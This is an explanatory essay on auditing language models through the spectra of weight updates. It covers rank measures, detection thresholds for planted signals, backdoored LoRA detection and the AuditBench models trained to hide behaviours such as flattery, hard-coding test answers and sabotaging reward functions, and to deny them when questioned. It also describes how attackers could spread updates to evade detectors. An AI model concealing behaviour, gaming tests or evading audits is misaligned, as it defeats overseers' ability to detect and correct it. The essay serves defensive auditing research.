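# Are distributed, high-rank computations harder to audit than concentrated ones?

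## Rank, concentration and what an audit has to establish

A neural network computes by multiplying lists of numbers, called activations, by tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Training sets the entries of the matrices, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A large language model has hundreds of weight matrices, many with millions of entries. People design the training procedure but not what the model learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). An audit investigates such a model to detect a hidden behaviour, explain a mechanism, or guarantee a bound on behaviour.

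Training can build a computation into a few strong directions of the weight matrices or spread it thinly over many. The spread-out kind seems likely to be harder to audit, since a computation in a few directions leaves fewer things to inspect. Teaching a model to reason by ordinary training makes diffuse changes to a great many parameters, so Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, confined the change in each matrix to a single direction. This leaves one number per matrix to read at each token (a word or piece of a word). Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, don't constrain training but look for concentration afterwards. They subtract a base model's weights from those of its retrained version and report that the strongest directions of the difference correspond to newly acquired behaviours. Their method would struggle to detect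 a behaviour that left no strong direction.

If that reasoning holds in general, an auditor could use a number computed from a matrix to predict that a computation will be hard to audit. Several such numbers are in use, and they give different results.

### Singular values and the measures built on them

A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns turns an activation of n numbers into an output of m numbers. Singular value decomposition rewrites W as a sum of simple pieces:

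W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Here v₁ is a direction in the input space, u₁ is a direction in the output space, and σ₁ is a strength, called the singular value. Applying the piece to an activation means taking the activation's component along v₁, multiplying it by σ₁, and using the result as the coefficient of u₁. The matrix's output is the sum of these results over all the pieces. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, as are the output directions, so the pieces do not interfere. By convention, the singular values are listed from largest to smallest, and the list is the matrix's spectrum. The sum of their squares, E, is the matrix's energy (its squared Frobenius norm).

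Each measure below summarizes the spectrum in one number. In the formula for effective rank, pᵢ = σᵢ²/E is the share of energy in direction i.

| Measure | Formula | Spectrum 3, 1, 1, 1 | One 10 and a hundred 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | number of singular values above zero | 4 | 101 |
| Stable rank | E / σ₁² | 1.33 | 2 |
| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.71 | 3.96 |
| Effective rank | exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ) | 2.31 | 20 |
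| Mode concentration, top direction | σ₁² / E | 75% | 50% |

A matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1 has rank 4, but measures that weight directions by their energy give lower counts. The squared singular values are 9, 1, 1 and 1, so the total energy is 12. The stable rank is 12/9, or 1.33. The participation ratio is 12²/(9² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 144/84, or 1.71. The energy shares are 3/4, 1/12, 1/12 and 1/12; their entropy is 0.837, and the exponential of that entropy is 2.31.

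Mode concentration for the top direction is one divided by stable rank. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) includes it, along with spectral entropy and three other statistics, in a baseline for auditing retrained models. None of the measures in the table depends on the overall size of W. Multiplying W by ten increases the energy a hundredfold but leaves every entry in the table unchanged. *Complexity-Guided Component-wise Initialization for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) therefore pairs effective rank, which describes the shape of the spectrum, with the Frobenius norm, which describes its scale.

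The measures diverge in the last column of the table, where a single direction of strength 10 carries half the energy and a hundred weak directions share the rest. Stable rank is 2, but effective rank is 20 because entropy gives far more weight to a long tail. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) notes the same difference between effective rank and the participation ratio. The gap also appears in real networks. In *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models*, Jha and Reagen (2025) widened one type of layer in a 130-million-parameter language model from one to eight times the model's basic width and measured the spread of its activations. The entropy-based count grew roughly in proportion to width (an exponent of about 1.07), while the participation ratio grew less regularly, with an exponent of only about 0.60. Whether wider layers use proportionally more directions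 therefore depends on whether weak directions are counted.

Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, needed both kinds of measure for a similar reason. In 1,045 of 4,084 small training runs, one direction dominated the activations to the end, but a tail of other directions survived. The average stable rank of these runs was 1.17. In another 1,106 runs, one direction dominated and the tail disappeared. Stable rank is near 1 in both groups, so separating them required effective rank.

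### One name, several quantities

Authors use these names loosely, so figures from different papers may not be comparable. The most common source of confusion is whether the singular values are squared. *Beyond Perplexity* (Shivagunde, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) computes effective rank from unsquared singular values. So does RankMe, a measure of representation quality reviewed in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026). For a matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1, 1, this formula gives 3.46, while the squared version gives 2.31. *Differential Functionalism* (2026) uses "effective rank" to mean the participation ratio, which is 1.71 for the same matrix.

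Stable rank has the same problem. Many researchers study the covariance matrix of a layer's activations, which shows how the layer's coordinates vary together over a set of inputs. The eigenvalues of that matrix are already squared singular values of the activation data, up to a constant, but *TGO-I* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) squares them again to compute stable rank. The example would then score 1.04 instead of 1.33. Arputharaj and colleagues point out the reverse case, in which a metric called NE Sum is the stable rank of centred data under another name.

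The choice of what to measure matters as much as the formula for effective rank. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) applies a single definition to weights, to gradients (the corrections that training computes) and to activation features. Unlike the spectrum of a weight matrix, the spectrum of an activation covariance depends on the inputs, and it can look concentrated because the inputs varied little. Measuring one matrix at a time can also mislead. *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026) reports that in small networks that had learned modular arithmetic, the solution used the full rank of every weight matrix, while the path of the whole set of weights through training was low-rank. The structure lay in correlations between matrices, which cannot be detected from the spectrum of each matrix alone.

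### Weight updates and LoRA

Much of the evidence on auditing concerns fine-tuning, which continues a finished model's training on new data. The weight update is the fine-tuned matrix minus the original. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the rank of this update in advance. It freezes the original matrix, trains two thin matrices, B with r columns and A with r rows, and adds their product BA to the original. The rank of BA is at most r, which is called the nominal rank. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a nominal rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

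Nominal rank sets only an upper limit on an adapter's actual rank. *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters* (2026) counts how many of an adapter's singular values exceed what chance would produce, and calls this count a calibrated effective rank, which is another meaning of "effective rank". For adapters of nominal rank 1, 8, 16 and 64 on one language task, the median counts were 0, 1, 1 and 2.5. A rank-64 adapter may thus have very few directions that stand out, although the energy in the others need not be negligible.

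The columns of B and rows of A also have no meaning of their own. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) proves this by noting that for any invertible r × r matrix M, BA equals (BM⁻¹)(MA), so infinitely many pairs of factors produce the same update. Only at rank one are the factors unique up to scaling. Singular value decomposition of the product gives one set of directions, but it chooses them by strength and requires them to be orthogonal, and a model's concepts need not be orthogonal.

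It is also hard to audit a spread-out computation through a low-rank substitute, because the substitute can show that a concentrated solution exists without showing how the original works. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) examines learned matrices that translate a model's intermediate activations into predictions of the next word. In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, the best rank-64 approximation to the change that such a matrix makes retained only 59% of the change's energy, and cutting the matrix down to that rank raised the prediction error at the final layer by 54%. Yet a matrix trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full one, so low-rank training had found a different solution of similar quality.

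### Why rank cannot settle the question

The identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, is as distributed as a matrix can be by any spectral measure. All its singular values equal 1, so it has full rank, and its stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank take their largest possible values. Yet it can be described in one line, as ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The product of a column of random numbers and a row of random numbers has rank one and a mode concentration of 100%, but describing it requires listing every entry of both vectors.

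| Matrix with 4,096 rows and columns | Exact and stable rank | Non-zero entries | What a description needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 4,096 | 4,096 | one line |
| Random rotation | 4,096 | about 16.8 million | about 8.4 million numbers |
| All entries equal to 1 | 1 | about 16.8 million | one line |
| Product of two random vectors | 1 | about 16.8 million | about 8,200 numbers |

The comparison between the identity and a random rotation is the strongest case against spectral measures. The two matrices have identical singular values, so every measure built on singular values gives them the same score. Rank does limit how many numbers are needed to specify a matrix. An m × n matrix of rank r needs at most r(m + n), so a low-rank matrix always has a fairly short listing. But high rank doesn't imply a long description, because the matrix may follow a simple rule.

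Low rank also differs from sparsity, which means having few non-zero entries or few active units in a given coordinate system. Neither property implies the other, since the identity matrix is sparse but has full rank, and a matrix of ones is dense but has rank one. Rotating the coordinates can destroy sparsity but does not change the singular values, so the rank stays the same.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes three measures of an explanation's simplicity: the number of entities it posits, its description length in bits given some background theory, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. The paper warns that counting entities treats complex and simple ones alike. Rank is this kind of count, with directions as the entities. To be useful for comparing explanations of a network, description length must also count the bits needed to describe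 whatever the explanation leaves unexplained. Otherwise, an empty explanation would always be the shortest.

*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows the same separation in trained models. The experiment used 80 versions of a small language model, each fine-tuned with adapters of nominal rank 8 to follow a secret rule about which cars to buy. An investigating program was given ten of the model's decisions and the output of an interpretability tool, and wrote down the rule it inferred. A second program tested that rule on 90 further cases. All five attempts to find the rule "yes if the year is 2010 or earlier" succeeded. For a rule that combined fuel economy, interior and horsepower, five attempts produced five different wrong rules, with accuracies from 0.47 to 0.87.

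Wang and colleagues roughly gauged a rule's complexity by the accuracy of the best rule that uses only one attribute. This accuracy correlated with successful recovery for all nine methods they tried, at between 0.46 and 0.78. The correlation was 0.76 even for the method that used no interpretability tool and worked from the ten decisions alone, so much of the difficulty lay in the rule itself. The models shared a maximum rank of 8, but that limit does not fix the spectrum, so models with complex rules may also have used more of the eight directions. Since the limit was the same for every model, an auditor could not use it to predict which models would be hard to audit.

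### Features, dictionaries and circuits

A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French, that a model represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A layer with 4,096 coordinates can represent more than 4,096 features if their directions overlap and only a few are active at once, which is called superposition. The number of features is therefore separate from rank, and counting features has its own problems. Superposition can also make a single neuron respond to several unrelated concepts, which *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) names as a key challenge in auditing AI agents.

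Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are the standard attempt to undo the overlap. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of them, a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, with nearly all the coefficients f equal to zero for any one input. Training balances reconstruction accuracy against the number of entries used. The dictionary can include only directions that the model used on the SAE's training data. Zhong and Raghunathan stress this limit for backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. If the trigger never occurs in the data, the dictionary will have no entry for the backdoor.

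A low-rank computation can still involve many features. A rank-one adapter has to push an entire fine-tune through one direction, and *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* argues that its activations mix concepts for that reason. The identity matrix has full rank and passes on every feature unchanged, so an auditor can understand what it does without identifying any of them.

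A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that produces a given behaviour. Researchers test a proposed circuit by removing it to see whether the behaviour disappears, or by removing everything else to see whether the behaviour remains. A circuit with few parts is sparse in the model's components, but each part may still contain a full-rank matrix.

### Three tasks for an audit

Detecting a hidden behaviour is the least demanding goal for an audit. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) defines alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. Its 56 models each conceal one of 14 implanted behaviours, and an automated investigator succeeded if any of its ten guesses named the right one. One clue is enough, and it need not come from the weights, since the most successful tools only sampled text from the model. All the behaviours were implanted through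 adapters of nominal rank 64, yet the best tools helped a lot with models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions and only modestly with those that had learned from demonstrations. A strong direction in the weights can also be a clue if it stands far enough above the noise.

An audit that finds nothing is weaker evidence of absence than it may appear. *Position* (2026) argues that a model that suppresses a property during behavioural tests can leave the same record as a model without it, and that more skilful questioning does not remove the problem.

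Explaining a mechanism means describing how it produces the behaviour, and for this, description length matters more than the size of any one singular value. An auditor may take only minutes to find the direction that a backdoor uses and still not know what the model computes from it.

Guaranteeing a bound is an even stricter requirement, because the guarantee covers inputs that nobody has tried. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proves minimum accuracies for tiny transformers (the architecture behind language models) that pick the largest of several numbers. Understanding the mechanism made the proofs shorter, so proof length can be used to measure how good an explanation is. The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated and had no structure to exploit.

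Weak directions matter much more for a guarantee than for detection. For a matrix with singular values 3, 1, 1 and 1, a summary that keeps only the top direction holds 75% of the energy, which may be enough for detection. But when an input lies along the second direction, the true output is as long as the input, while the summary gives zero. The worst-case error depends on the largest singular value left out, however small its share of the energy.

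## Detecting a planted change in a noisy weight matrix

A concentrated change is provably easier to detect than a spread-out one if the auditor looks only for an unusually strong direction. The proof concerns an idealised matrix of random noise plus a planted signal. In an audit, the matrix would be a weight update, the signal would be the behaviour someone trained into the model, and the noise would be all the other changes training made to the weights.

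### The spiked-matrix model

Take a matrix with d rows and d columns whose entries are independent random numbers from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Add one direction, θuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors that point in random directions and θ is the strength of the signal. Statisticians call the result a spiked matrix. Dividing it by σ√d gives units in which the size of the matrix drops out:

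Y = c uvᵀ + noise, where c = θ/(σ√d)

In these units, the singular values of a large noise matrix fill the range from 0 to 2. The auditor has only Y, and checks whether its largest singular value, s₁, lies above that range. As the matrix grows:

- s₁ approaches 2 if c ≤ 1
- s₁ approaches c + 1/c if c > 1

The switch at c = 1 is the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché threshold. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005) proved it for a related problem, the covariance matrix of random data, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. With as many samples as variables, the largest eigenvalue separates from the rest only if the variance along one direction is more than twice the variance along the others.

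Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) proved the version given here in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, and the threshold follows from their argument. A planted direction creates a new singular value z above the noise only if φ(z) = 1/c, where φ(z) is the average of z/(z² − t²) over the noise's singular values t. For square Gaussian noise, φ(z) is (z − √(z² − 4))/2, which equals 1 at z = 2 and falls towards zero as z grows. The equation therefore has the solution z = c + 1/c when c is above 1, but no solution when c is below 1, because 1/c is then greater than 1.

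The same transition appears in models of training. In *Spectral Dynamics in Deep Networks* (2026), updates accumulate in a weight matrix for some time before the first singular value leaves the noise range.

### One direction against sixteen

Suppose the planted direction has strength c = 3. The largest singular value is then 3 + 1/3, or about 3.33, which is well above 2. The signal's energy is 3² = 9. If the same energy is divided equally among 16 perpendicular directions, each has energy 9/16 and therefore strength 0.75. This is below the threshold, so the largest singular value stays at 2, and an auditor who looks only at that value cannot tell the matrix from pure noise.

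Stable rank also reveals the single strong direction much more clearly than the 16 weak ones. A noise matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has an energy of about 4,096 in these units, so its stable rank is 4,096/2² = 1,024. Adding the strong direction lowers it to 369, while adding the weak ones raises it only to 1,026.

The threshold of 1 applies when the number of planted directions stays fixed as the matrix grows. *BBP Phase Transition for an Extensive Number of Outliers* (Forner, Maloney and Rosenow, 2025) studies equally strong signals that occupy a fixed share ρ of the matrix's directions. For a square matrix and small ρ, its formula for the critical strength c is approximately c² = 1 + 2.38ρ^(1/3). Because of the cube root, the critical strength rises steeply as ρ increases from zero. If a signal occupies 1% of the directions, each one needs a strength of about 1.23 before the group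 separates from the noise. Spreading a change across more directions therefore raises the strength each direction needs, in addition to weakening each one.

### What total energy reveals

An auditor who knows the noise level can still detect the spread signal easily by measuring the matrix's energy instead, which is the sum of its d² squared entries. In the normalised units, each squared entry of pure noise has mean 1/d and variance 2/d², so the energy has mean d and variance 2. Its standard deviation is therefore about 1.4 whatever the size of the matrix. The planted signal adds 9 on average, whether it lies in one direction or 16. That is more than six standard deviations, so the auditor can be almost certain that something has changed.

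Detecting the signal from the matrix's total energy requires knowing the noise level σ precisely. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the signal makes up only 0.2% of that energy, so an auditor who misjudged σ by about 0.1% could miss the signal or detect one that isn't there. A largest singular value of 3.33 would still stand out despite a much larger error in σ. Concentration therefore makes detection more robust, even where detection is possible without it.

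Two results support the energy test. In *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, Ahnouch and Elaachak calculate a chi-square divergence, which measures how much the distribution of noisy matrices with a signal differs from that of noise alone. For signals with several directions, the leading term is half the square of the signal's total energy in normalised units. How the energy is divided among directions affects only the later terms, which matter more as the signal gets stronger. The leading term also includes products of the energies of different directions, so testing each singular value separately discards some of the evidence.

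Carpentier and Nickl (2015), in *On signal detection and confidence sets for low rank inference problems*, considered an auditor who has n noisy random measurements of an unknown d × d matrix. The smallest Frobenius norm at which the auditor can reliably detect a signal does not depend on the signal's rank k, but the squared error they give for standard recovery methods grows in proportion to kd/n. In this setting, a high-rank signal is therefore harder to reconstruct than a low-rank one with the same Frobenius norm, but no harder to detect.

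### Detecting a change without locating it

An energy test returns a single number, which doesn't show which inputs the change affects or what it does to them. The largest singular value comes with a pair of singular vectors, which estimate the planted u and v. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi also calculated that, for a square matrix, the squared overlap between the estimated and true directions approaches 1 − 1/c² above the threshold and zero below it. At c = 3 the squared overlap is 0.89, so the auditor has nearly the right direction. At c = 0.75 the leading singular vectors of the matrix are unrelated to the planted ones.

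Extra knowledge about the signal can make detection possible below the spectral threshold. One example is knowing that the signal is sparse, since the singular values contain no information about sparsity. *Fundamental limits of detection in the spiked Wigner model* (2018) cites proofs that, for certain sparse planted directions in symmetric matrices, both near-certain detection and estimation are possible below the threshold.

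Real matrices are finite, so the threshold is not sharp. Ahnouch and Elaachak simulated 128 × 128 matrices with one planted direction at four strengths and set the cut-off for s₁ so that 5% of pure-noise matrices exceeded it. The table compares their detection rates with those the energy calculation above implies for a total-energy test with the same false-alarm rate.

| Strength θ | c | Detected by s₁ | Detected by total energy (calculated) | Squared overlap in the limit |
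|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 | 0.75 | 8.9% | 11% | 0 |
| 12 | 1.06 | 31.4% | 20% | 0.11 |
| 18 | 1.59 | 100% | 56% | 0.60 |
| 30 | 2.65 | 100% | over 99% | 0.86 |

Concentration helps most at c = 1.59, where testing the largest singular value detects the signal every time and testing total energy detects it only slightly more than half the time. At c = 1.06 the signal is technically above the threshold, but the singular value test misses it two times out of three and the estimated direction is nearly useless.

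At c = 0.75, no test can reliably detect a single planted direction. In large matrices, the divergence that Ahnouch and Elaachak calculated approaches (1 − c⁴)^(−1/2) − 1, and a test's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by at most half the square root of that divergence. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the detection rate is at most about 28%. Sixteen such directions together, however, are easy to detect from their total energy.

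An auditor should not use the theoretical edge of the noise, which is 2, as a cut-off, because the largest singular value of a finite noise matrix fluctuates around it. In the simulations, this value exceeded the edge in 12.9% of the pure-noise matrices.

### False detections from a wrong noise model

All these results assume that the noise has independent entries with equal variance. Ahnouch and Elaachak ran their procedure on matrices that contained only noise, so every detection was false. When the noise matched the assumption, the procedure reported at least one direction in 9.4% of cases, close to its target of 10%. When some rows had larger variance than others, it did so in 98.2% of cases and reported an average of 3.6 directions. The false detection rate was 90.4% for noise with correlated blocks and 43.7% for noise in which extreme entries were more common than in a normal distribution.

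The errors occur when rows with high variance stretch the noise's singular values beyond the expected edge, or when correlated entries act like a planted direction. A single very large entry can also produce an outlier, because a matrix with one non-zero entry has rank one and a singular value equal to the size of that entry. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) checks for such entries by shuffling a weight matrix, which destroys the correlations but keeps the magnitudes. If outliers remain after shuffling, abnormally large entries are producing them. In the small networks studied there, these outliers appeared when test accuracy collapsed, but they did not represent a learned direction.

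An auditor can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss part of the signal as noise. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (Dewage, Pensky and colleagues, 2026) divides the singular values of attention matrices from 11 trained transformers into outliers and a noise-like remainder. (Attention is the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens.) Removing the outliers from one of the models, Mistral-7B, brought its scores on three benchmarks close to chance. Removing the same number of singular values from the remainder did less damage, but not a negligible amount. Part of what a trained model has learned therefore lies in directions that look like noise.

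### Twenty-six public adapters

Nobody knows the noise distribution of a trained adapter, so Ahnouch and Elaachak constructed a substitute from each adapter's weights. They shuffled the channels of its two factors 999 times and recalculated the singular values each time. To get the p-value of an observed singular value, they counted the shuffled values at least as large, added one, and divided by 1,000. They then selected the components that were significant at the 10% level after a standard correction for multiple tests.

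They applied the shuffling test to 26 public LoRA adapters for six families of models, with 684 modules (adapted weight matrices) in total. The median module had one surprising component, meaning one stronger than chance would produce. A common rule of thumb, which keeps enough components to retain 95% of the energy, kept a median of three. That rule counts the components needed to reconstruct the update, which can include unsurprising ones. Whether the unsurprising components affect behaviour remains open. One adapter got 18 of 24 test questions right both with and without them, but 24 questions are too few to be conclusive.

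In the adapters mentioned earlier, which had nominal ranks from 1 to 64 and were trained to recognise paraphrases, the median rose only from 0 to 2.5. The 0 at rank 1 is odd, because a rank-one update is as concentrated as an update can be.

The zero probably comes from the test. A rank-one update has only one nonzero singular value, the product of the lengths of its two factors, and shuffling the entries of a vector does not change its length. Every shuffled copy therefore ties with the original, giving a p-value of exactly 1, as reported for this adapter. The shuffling test is much more sensitive to how an adapter's energy is arranged than to how much energy there is, so it could miss a large change spread evenly over all the adapter's directions.

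### From a surprising direction to an explanation

Security researchers used spectral outliers to find poisoned training data before LoRA adapters existed. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), Tran, Li and Mądry studied image classifiers whose training data included mislabelled pictures with a small added mark, such as a single coloured pixel. A network trained on such data gives the attacker's chosen label to any picture with the mark.

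Their method collects the network's internal representations of all the training images with a given label, subtracts the average, and finds the strongest direction of variation. It then removes the images that lie furthest along that direction and retrains the network. In one attack with 500 poisoned images among 5,000 clean ones, 7 poisoned images remained after the removal, and the attack's success rate fell from 89.8% to 1.5%. The method required the poisoned images' mark to be strong enough relative to the natural variation among clean images. It failed on raw pixels but worked on learned representations, where training had amplified the mark. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models of program code, and *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still describes it as a way to identify poisoned samples.

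Tran and colleagues could trace the outlying direction back to particular images, which a person could then inspect for the mark. Someone who downloads an adapter usually has no training data to inspect, so *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) used only the weights. The team replaced the theoretical noise model with 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for each of three model families, and trained a simple classifier on 20 statistics of each adapter's updates. The classifier correctly labeled all 100 held-out adapters in every family.

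No single statistic was enough, but concentration was more informative than size. The top direction's share of the summed singular values scored between 0.75 and 0.83, and the Frobenius norm, which measures size, scored between 0.57 and 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Which statistic works better may depend on the attack and on the clean adapters used for comparison, since in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) size statistics alone separated poisoned from clean adapters perfectly. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew of their detector could spread the malicious update over more directions, which they did not test.

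They then checked whether an auditor could tell from the strongest direction what the backdoor did, which was to make a model output the word "HACKED" when a trigger appeared. For one matrix in the Llama adapters, they listed the 20 tokens that the strongest direction promoted most and recorded the position of the first fragment of "HACKED", or 21 if it was absent. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the average position was 4.75, so an auditor who read the list would probably have noticed the word. At 1% the average was 20.35, so the fragment was usually missing from the list, even though the detector made no errors on a test set that included adapters poisoned at that rate.

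## Finding hidden behaviours from the leading directions of a weight update

If an auditor cannot read a strong direction as a list of words, they can still add only that direction to the base model and question the resulting model. In 2026, researchers tried this on AuditBench, a collection of 56 models that each hide one behaviour. The method exposed most of the behaviours in models trained one way but few in models trained another way. The first group also had more concentrated updates, but the two groups' training data differed too, so it is hard to tell whether concentration made those models easier to audit.

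### How the AuditBench models hide a behaviour

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to play a fictitious assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a particular context. For example, a model with "contextual optimism" gives only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

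The team implanted every behaviour in two ways. Transcript-trained models learned from 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour and half of which were ordinary. Document-trained models learned from descriptions of the behaviour instead of examples, using 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown it.

After this stage, many of the models readily confessed, describing their hidden behaviour when asked. A model competently hiding something would not, so the team trained them against confession. An automated attacker extracted confessions from another AI playing PRISM-4, and a second program rewrote the responses to remove the admissions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) taught the models to imitate the cleaned responses. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also penalised the original confessions, and its models confessed less often. Combining 14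 behaviours with two ways of implanting them and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

The team trained a second LoRA adapter for concealment while keeping the first frozen, then added the two together. A finished model's weight update is thus the sum of a change that created the behaviour and a change that mainly hides it. An auditor would like to undo only the second.

### Success rates by tool and by training method

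The automated investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions the target until it has written 25,000 tokens and then makes its ten guesses. The team ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

The most useful tools made the model produce text outside its usual role. Prefilling fixes the first words of the model's response. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text outside any conversation. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time.

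| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success over all models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that read or alter activations helped only on the easiest targets. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On KTO models, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The training method mattered more than most tools. Averaged over all tools, success was 51.3% on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 22.2% on transcript-trained models with KTO concealment. On the latter, no tool beat ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points.

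These rates depend on the investigator as well as on the model. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without scaffolding, the investigator never used it. In another case, a model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, which were a clue to the behaviour, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might have succeeded with the same evidence.

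### Cutting each update to one direction

The researchers who tried the single-direction method began with the spectra of the updates. In one document-trained model with contextual optimism, most of the updated matrices had stable ranks between 1 and 2, which means that the top direction held between half and all of the energy. They guessed that this direction carried the implanted behaviour and that the weaker directions carried the concealment. Deleting the weaker directions would then leave a model that had the behaviour but no training to hide it. They called the method SVD rank truncation, after singular value decomposition, and applied it to all 56 adapters:

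1. Decompose the update to each matrix, keep only the first piece, σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ, and add it to the base model's matrix.
2. Put 15 generic prompts to the resulting model, each of which invites it to admit to an unusual trait.
3. Give the 15 responses to GPT-5, an OpenAI model, and ask it for ten possible hidden behaviours.
4. Have another model judge whether any of the ten is correct.

Across nine repeats, the whole procedure succeeded on 85–98% of document-trained models and 18–38% of transcript-trained models. With its full update, the model with contextual optimism responded to one prompt by writing that it sometimes hedged too much. With one direction per matrix, it wrote that it might be too agreeable towards users with certain professional affiliations, and it suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher.

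Most of the method's failures were on behaviours that need a special context, such as slipping messages into synthetic training data or adding flaws to reward functions. It did well on more visible behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong.

The stable ranks of the transcript-trained models' updates were also less tightly clustered near 1. So the models with more concentrated updates were easier to audit, as a spectral theory of audit difficulty would predict.

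### Other explanations for the gap

The researchers offered a second explanation. At best, truncation restores the model as it was before concealment training, and the 15 prompts then work mainly by getting that model to confess. Before concealment training, document-trained models confessed 59% of the time and transcript-trained models only 10.5% of the time. A method that relies on confession should therefore do much better on document-trained models, even if the two groups had identical spectra. Telling the explanations apart would require testing whether stable rank correlates with success among models trained in the same way, where confession rates vary less for reasons unrelated to the spectrum.

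Scaffolded text completion, which does not use the weights, identified the behaviour in 86.6% of runs on the same document-trained models with SFT concealment and 82.6% with KTO concealment. These models have learned to produce documents about PRISM-4, so when asked to continue raw text, they produce something close to their training data. This method does not depend on how many directions the update occupies.

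The researchers reported a higher mean success rate for truncation than for any AuditBench tool, but the results are not directly comparable. They used GPT-5 as the investigator, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. They plotted the spectra of adapters for Qwen 3 14B, while AuditBench's published success rates are all for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, although it includes a Qwen version of every model. The KTO models have also changed. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs had mistakenly taught the models to write the user's side of the conversation, so the AuditBench team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the audits.

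Even at face value, truncation's advantage over scaffolded text completion is small. If the two ends of each reported range correspond to the two concealment methods, truncation averaged about 60% across the four groups, against 58.0% for text completion. Truncation also requires the base model to compute the update, while text completion requires only the ability to sample from the finished model.

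The researchers acknowledged that the idea that behaviour and concealment occupy separate singular directions is a guess, and low stable rank does not imply it. Suppose the behaviour adapter contributes uvᵀ to a matrix and the concealment adapter contributes u′v′ᵀ, where all four vectors have length 1, the output directions u and u′ are perpendicular, and the input directions v and v′ have a cosine of 0.5. The sum has an energy of 2 and squared singular values of 1.5 and 0.5, so its stable rank is 1.33, well within the range in the experiment. But its strongest output direction is (u + u′)/√2, which mixes behaviour and concealment equally, so truncation would keep some of each. If the two adapters used exactly the same input direction, the sum would have rank one and truncation would change nothing.

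The two changes separate cleanly when they are perpendicular on both the input and output sides. Even then, the first direction corresponds to the stronger change, which is not necessarily the hidden behaviour.

Truncation might also work for the simpler reason that it weakens the update. At a stable rank of 2, it removes half of the update's energy, which may reduce concealment whichever directions remain. Shrinking the full update by the same amount would test this, as would keeping only the second direction. The most basic control would be to give GPT-5 the untruncated models' answers to the same 15 prompts. Without such comparisons, the high success rate on document-trained models cannot be attributed to the first direction in particular.

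### A model with 52 trained biases

The researchers also tried truncation on a model from an earlier auditing exercise, which had learned to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models. A reward model scores responses during training, in place of a human judge. The supposed biases included higher scores for camelCase variable names and for needless decimals, as in "15.0 push-ups". Sheshadri and colleagues note that three of four human teams found this model's hidden objective in the original exercise.

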